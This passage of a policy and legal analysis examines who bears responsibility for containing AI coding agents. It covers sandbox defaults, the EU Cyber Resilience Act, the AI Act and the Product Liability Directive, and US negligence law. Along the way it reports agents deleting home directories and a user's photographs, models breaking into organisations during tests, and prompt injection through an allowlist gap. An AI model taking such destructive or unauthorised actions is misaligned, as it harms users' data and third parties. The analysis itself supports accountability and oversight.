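Claude Code's sandbox leaves a gap of this kind because it hides only the credential files that a user has named, so any login keys the user hasn't named remain readable. If those keys leaked, Anthropic could reasonably say that the setting was available, and the user could reasonably say that a sandbox ought to hide login keys by default.

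CoSAI proposes naming one accountable party for each component. This makes it harder to shift blame and would help a company that bought a model, a platform and an agent from three suppliers. But naming a party doesn't ensure that it acts. Under the cloud model, Deep Root Analytics was clearly responsible for its own settings, but it still left the voter records exposed.

Naming one party as responsible for a whole component can also be too coarse, because several parties may make decisions about it. In Claude Code, Anthropic decides whether the sandbox starts with the agent, an administrator may require it to stay on, and a developer decides which commands to exempt. If only one of them were accountable for the sandbox, the other two could make careless choices without being held responsible.

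### Tying duties to control of each setting

The alternative is to assign the duties for each decision to whoever controls it. The table applies this rule to some of the decisions from earlier cases.

| Decision | Who controls it | What that party should do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sandbox starts with the agent | Vendor | Choose a safe starting state and describe what it leaves open |
| Which domains the product cannot work without | Vendor | Check everything that can be done through them |
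| Whether employees may remove the sandbox | Deployer, if the vendor supplies a lock | Set the lock and confirm that it works on each machine |
| Which folders and credentials the agent receives | User, within any limits the deployer sets | Give it only what the task needs |
| Whether to use an override | User, unless the deployer forbids it | Make sure something else contains the agent |
| How a connected remote tool behaves | Tool maker | Tell users about changes that affect what they approved |

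This closes the gap over credential files. Anthropic controls the starting list, so it should include the usual places where developers keep keys. The user controls additions, so they should add any oddly named password file that only they could have known about. After a leak, it would be fairly easy to tell who had left something out.

The rule rests on the same moral principle as the case for a vendor's duty, because control alone doesn't create a duty. The party that controls a setting can usually prevent the harm most easily, since anyone else would first have to persuade that party to change it.

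A vendor could abuse the rule by adding an obscure setting, leaving it in a dangerous state and announcing that users now control it. To prevent this, users should count as having control only when they know the setting exists, understand what it does and can change it without losing the use of the product. An office worker faced with a list of network domains doesn't have control in this sense. Even when users do have control, the vendor is still responsible for the setting's default.

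The rule also handles overrides better than CoSAI's six-level scale of autonomy, which is based on one for self-driving cars. At the two lowest levels, where a person starts every action, the user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does. Once the agent carries out steps under an approved plan, accountability moves to the application developer. At the two highest levels, where the agent works largely alone, its supplier shares accountability. That is reasonable when the vendor designed the agent to work alone. But a Claude Code user can move the agent up the scale by skipping permission prompts, and it would be strange if that made Anthropic more accountable for the result.

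CoSAI partly avoids this by keeping the organisation accountable for how far an agent may act alone. If duty follows control, the user is responsible for skipping the prompts, and Anthropic is responsible for what auto mode approves in the many accounts where it made that mode the default.

Responsibility for remote tools is harder to divide, because control over them is split between companies that may have no contract with each other. The tool maker controls what the tool does, and the user or deployer controls whether the agent stays connected to it. Pik writes that most makers of tool servers don't think they owe security to the people who connect to them, and tells customers, "You approved the tool. You own the risk." That is fair for the version they approved. But if the maker later adds the power to delete records without telling anyone, the customer's only control over the new risk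 is to disconnect a tool they have no reason to distrust.

Customers also need a way to tell whether a vendor has done its part. The NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) notes that cloud customers usually can't test the provider's infrastructure themselves and suggests relying on outside assessments and certifications. CoSAI wants agent suppliers to provide at least a description of how the agent behaves, documentation of how a person can override it, and an independent audit report. For the most autonomous agents, it also asks for a test of the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. This evidence would show whether the emergency stop had been tested, but it probably wouldn't have revealed the hole in Cowork's allowlist, which Anthropic's own engineers had missed.

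CoSAI sets no penalty for a party that neglects its duties, leaving the consequences to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policies. It advises companies to settle those consequences in their agreements with vendors. A bank can negotiate such an agreement, but a developer who downloads a coding agent usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

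## What the law requires of vendors and deployers

A vendor's standard terms are only part of the law that governs its agent. Some laws impose duties that authorities can enforce against a vendor even if its product has never caused harm. Others determine who pays after a loss. The EU has detailed legislation of both kinds. The United States relies mostly on general rules of negligence, product liability and contract, which courts apply case by case.

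### Secure by default in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must release products in a "secure by default configuration" and let users return to it. This makes safe defaults a legal duty, whereas CISA could only recommend them on moral and practical grounds. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree to depart from this requirement only for a tailor-made product, so a bank could not agree to accept an off-the-shelf coding agent with an insecure default.

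The act does not mention sandboxes. Its requirements depend on a risk assessment by the manufacturer, who must consider foreseeable use, the environment in which the product runs and the assets it should protect. A manufacturer that decides a requirement doesn't apply must justify this in its technical documentation. The act also requires manufacturers to limit the damage from incidents and protect data against changes the user has not authorised. A vendor that ships a coding agent with its sandbox off might argue that permission prompts or a classifier already make the default secure, but these requirements seem to make that argument weak if the agent can run any shell command.

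Products must also have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they go on sale. The Frontier Model Forum calls prompt injection an unsolved problem, so if every susceptibility to it counted as such a vulnerability, no vendor could lawfully sell an agent. A vendor could argue that a sandbox leaves an attacker with little to exploit, which would be another reason to turn one on.

Under the act as adopted, these requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and they cover products already on the market only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that reporting obligations took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, and these cover older products too. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that manufacturers must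 give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. An attack through a flaw like the one in Cowork's list of permitted domains would easily fit these rules, but a deletion caused by the model's own mistake is harder to classify.

The European Union classes hypervisors and certain container systems, which users need for isolation, as "important products". These need a more demanding assessment before sale than an ordinary application does. Building such a tool into an agent does not by itself subject the whole agent to that assessment.

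Open-source software falls under the act only if someone supplies it commercially. Signs of commercial supply include charging for the program and using it to sell other services. Zechner's personal release of Pi therefore seems to fall outside the act. Earendil Works, which took over Pi, would have a manufacturer's full duties if it made money from the program. If it only supported Pi's development for others to use commercially, it might count as an "open-source software steward", with lighter duties. A company that sold a product built on Pi would have to check that Pi did not make the product insecure, even if Pi were exempt.

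The act puts these duties on manufacturers, not on the companies that use their products. Those companies can still demand stricter security when they buy an agent.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives duties to both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A freelancer is therefore a deployer when using Claude Code on a client's project, but not when using it to sort family photographs.

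The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and make the systems robust and secure. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

Most coding agents and office assistants fall outside these rules because the act classifies systems mainly by use, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and education. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk even if it cannot run commands, and being able to erase a disk does not by itself make an agent high-risk. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

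Even the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Once they apply, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. For an ordinary coding agent, then, the Cyber Resilience Act matters more to containment than the AI Act does.

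### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software as a product. According to the introductory recitals of the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

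A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor cannot escape liability by documenting the gaps in its sandbox. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including a user's lapse of concentration. The recitals refer to a machine operator, but a developer who approves a prompt without reading it, after approving dozens that day, is in much the same position. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

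Courts also consider the manufacturer's intended users, so they could reasonably expect more protection from Cowork than from Claude Code. But a better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect, so a claimant could not win simply by pointing out that Codex ships with its sandbox on.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which might include logs. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same after an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use, such as the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle. An agent that empties the home directory when asked to tidy a project also looks like an obvious malfunction, though the vendor may try to rebut the presumption. If technical complexity makes proof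 excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works.

A vendor is also liable for defective components it built into the product, such as a model from another company. The injured person can claim the whole loss from either company. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the vendor's liability if the attacker exploited a defect in the product. This matters for prompt injection, because the attacker is often impossible to find.

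A vendor would probably not be liable for a faulty MCP server that the user found and added, unless the agent itself was also defective. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not take responsibility for another company's component merely by making a connection possible or recommending certain brands.

The vendor has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The defence will be hard to use for accidental deletion or prompt injection, since both are publicly known and vendors have written about them.

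Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work. A leak does not count as destruction, so if an agent sent someone's files to a stranger, that person would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's data protection rules, which also require deployers to keep personal data secure. A company that builds an agent for its own use counts as that agent's manufacturer, but one that only uses a vendor's agent does not.

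The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, which would have left products released on that day under neither set of rules, because the old rules cover only products released before 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. An agent already on sale can come under the new rules later, because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release.

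Each member state must also write the directive into national law. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October and that the act also lets courts demand evidence from third parties. In a case against the maker of an agent's harness, a German court could therefore order a separate model provider to disclose evidence. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft law, though the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

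Britain may also come to treat software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed this change on 8 October. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

### Negligence and defective products in the United States

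No general federal law in the United States requires software to be secure by default. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as advertising isolation that a product doesn't provide. A person who has lost files would usually have to sue.

A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with no attendant aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by its size, L:

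B < P × L

Suppose running an agent's sandbox by default costs $4 per user per year, including the cost of the work it blocks, and an agent without one destroys files worth $8,000 each time it goes badly wrong. Leaving the sandbox off is negligent if turning it on would prevent more than one such loss a year for every 2,000 users, since $8,000 ÷ 2,000 = $4. No vendor appears to have published the figures needed to apply the formula to a real agent. Courts rarely calculate so exactly, and a jury may instead ask what a careful company would have done.

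The formula also applies to the user. If turning on the sandbox takes one command, the user's burden is tiny, so both parties can be negligent in the same accident. Most states then reduce the user's compensation by their share of the fault. In many of these states, a user who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. In a few other states, any fault by the user defeats the claim.

Product liability law may also apply, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That early ruling involved a chatbot rather than an agent, and the court did not decide whether the design was defective. Where product liability applies, a claimant in many states must show that a reasonable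 alternative design would have reduced the risk.

Many states have an economic loss rule, which keeps customers from suing outside their contract for purely financial losses. The rule generally does not apply when a product damages the customer's other property, but courts have not agreed on whether data count as property, so the rule may block claims over lost files.

### What vendors' terms disclaim

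The contract usually favours the vendor. In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and told users to check output, "including using human review as appropriate". It limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. In its consumer terms from 2025, Anthropic also supplied its services "as is" and told users not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". It limited its liability to the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Both companies revise their terms, so a claim depends on the version in force when the loss occurred.

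A user can check an AI-generated paragraph before relying on it, but checking whether an agent should have deleted files doesn't help once they are gone. To supervise the agent effectively, the user would have to review each action in advance, and it is doubtful whether such approval amounts to meaningful consent.

American courts often enforce terms like these, but may refuse if a term is grossly unfair or the vendor was grossly negligent. The terms bind only people who accepted them. Nick Davidov's wife, whose photographs Cowork deleted, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms, and the organisations that AI companies' models broke into during tests had not agreed either.

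The European Union does not let a vendor limit or exclude its liability to an injured person under the directive. The vendor's contract terms can still affect liability for losses that the directive doesn't cover, subject to national law.

### One deleted home directory

Suppose a freelancer asks an agent to clean up a project and the agent deletes the home directory, which holds family photographs and files for a client. The agent has a sandbox, but it is off by default and the freelancer has never turned it on. The vendor released the product in the EU after 8 December 2026, and the freelancer pays $20 a month for it.

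| Loss | Under the EU directive | Under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that a free backup restores | No material loss to compensate | Little or no compensation |
| Photographs that a specialist recovers for a fee | The fee | The fee, if the claim survives the economic loss rule and the vendor's terms |
| Photographs lost for good | Financial losses; sentimental value only if national law allows | Usually little, because courts rarely compensate sentimental value |
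| Files for paid work | Nothing | The cost of redoing the work, with the same obstacles |

To avoid too many lawsuits, the European Union excludes claims for data that someone uses even partly for work. If the freelancer had put a family photograph in a professional portfolio, a claim for that photograph would probably be excluded too. The rule for physical property is more generous, so if the agent had damaged the laptop itself, the owner could claim for it despite using it partly for work.

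In the European claim, the unused sandbox would help the freelancer show that a safer default was practical, and so that the public could expect one. But the vendor could argue that the freelancer's negligence contributed to the loss, and ask the court to reduce or refuse compensation. The recitals give the example of negligently failing to install a security update. The comparison is only partly fair, because users are usually told about updates but may never learn that a sandbox exists. The vendor's argument would be stronger against someone who knew about the sandbox, and stronger still against someone who had deliberately removed one that was on by default.

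If the freelancer had turned the sandbox on, but it had failed to start and given no clear warning, there would be little basis for calling the freelancer negligent. The directive specifically lets courts consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

In the United States, an optional sandbox built by the vendor would be evidence of a reasonable alternative design. It would also reduce the vendor's burden under Hand's formula, because the vendor had already paid to build it. The vendor would reply that it offered the precaution and the user declined it.

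New York's highest court considered a similar defence in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a bus company had bought a school bus without an optional reversing alarm. The court held that a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product well and is aware of the device, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks of those uses. An expert who runs the agent inside a container could meet all three conditions. An office worker who has never heard of a sandbox would fail the first. The freelancer's case would depend on what the freelancer knew. Other states may follow different rules.

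The amount the freelancer recovers can differ greatly. Suppose recovering the photographs costs 1,500 and redoing the paid work costs 6,000, in euros or dollars, and the court puts 40% of the fault on the freelancer. Under the directive, the freelancer could recover €900, which is 60% of the cost of the photographs. An American court that accepted the whole claim would award $4,500, which is 60% of both costs. If it enforced a limit of six months' payments, the freelancer would receive $120.

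The developer who lost a home directory in December 2025 could not use the new directive, because that version of Claude Code went on the market before the directive's cutoff date. The old rules do not expressly cover deleted data, and the European Union acknowledges that those rules left unclear what counts as a product.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A NIST standard would not bind vendors directly, but Wallsten and Lam expect that it would probably become "the benchmark for reasonable diligence" in negligence cases. If NIST recommended that coding agents start in a sandbox, then after an accident the claimant's lawyer could show the jury the recommendation and call an expert to testify that careful vendors follow it. The vendor would have to explain why it had not followed the recommendation. It could still win, for instance by showing that the recommendation did not suit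 its product, but lawyers and insurers would start advising vendors to comply before anyone sued.

A vendor that followed the standard would have good evidence of reasonable care, but usually not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios. A whole industry can be careless, so a vendor cannot rely only on what its competitors do. Following a weak standard might not protect it either.

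State legislatures can give a voluntary standard more force. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A similar law for agents would give vendors a strong reason to adopt NIST's advice and make it more important for that advice to address defaults.

Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents could serve as evidence of good practice in the same way. Guidance addressed to deployers can also count against them. A bank that ignored a published recommendation to keep agents away from sensitive records would find it harder to argue that only the vendor was at fault.

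### No ruling on containment yet

As of early December 2026, no published court ruling, regulatory penalty or settlement appears to have decided whether the vendor, the deployer or the user should have contained an agent that caused harm.

The closest decisions concern chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave the customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision supports holding a company responsible for a system it presents to customers. It doesn't show how to divide responsibility between that company and the system's maker, because the maker was not part of the case.

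Several things may be keeping such disputes out of court. A low limit on liability makes a lawsuit over lost files pointless for most people. OpenAI's terms also send most disputes with American users to private arbitration, which can end without a public decision. In Europe, the new directive has only just begun to apply, and only to new products. Member states must publish their appeal courts' final judgments under the directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, so the first European rulings on agents should be easy to find.
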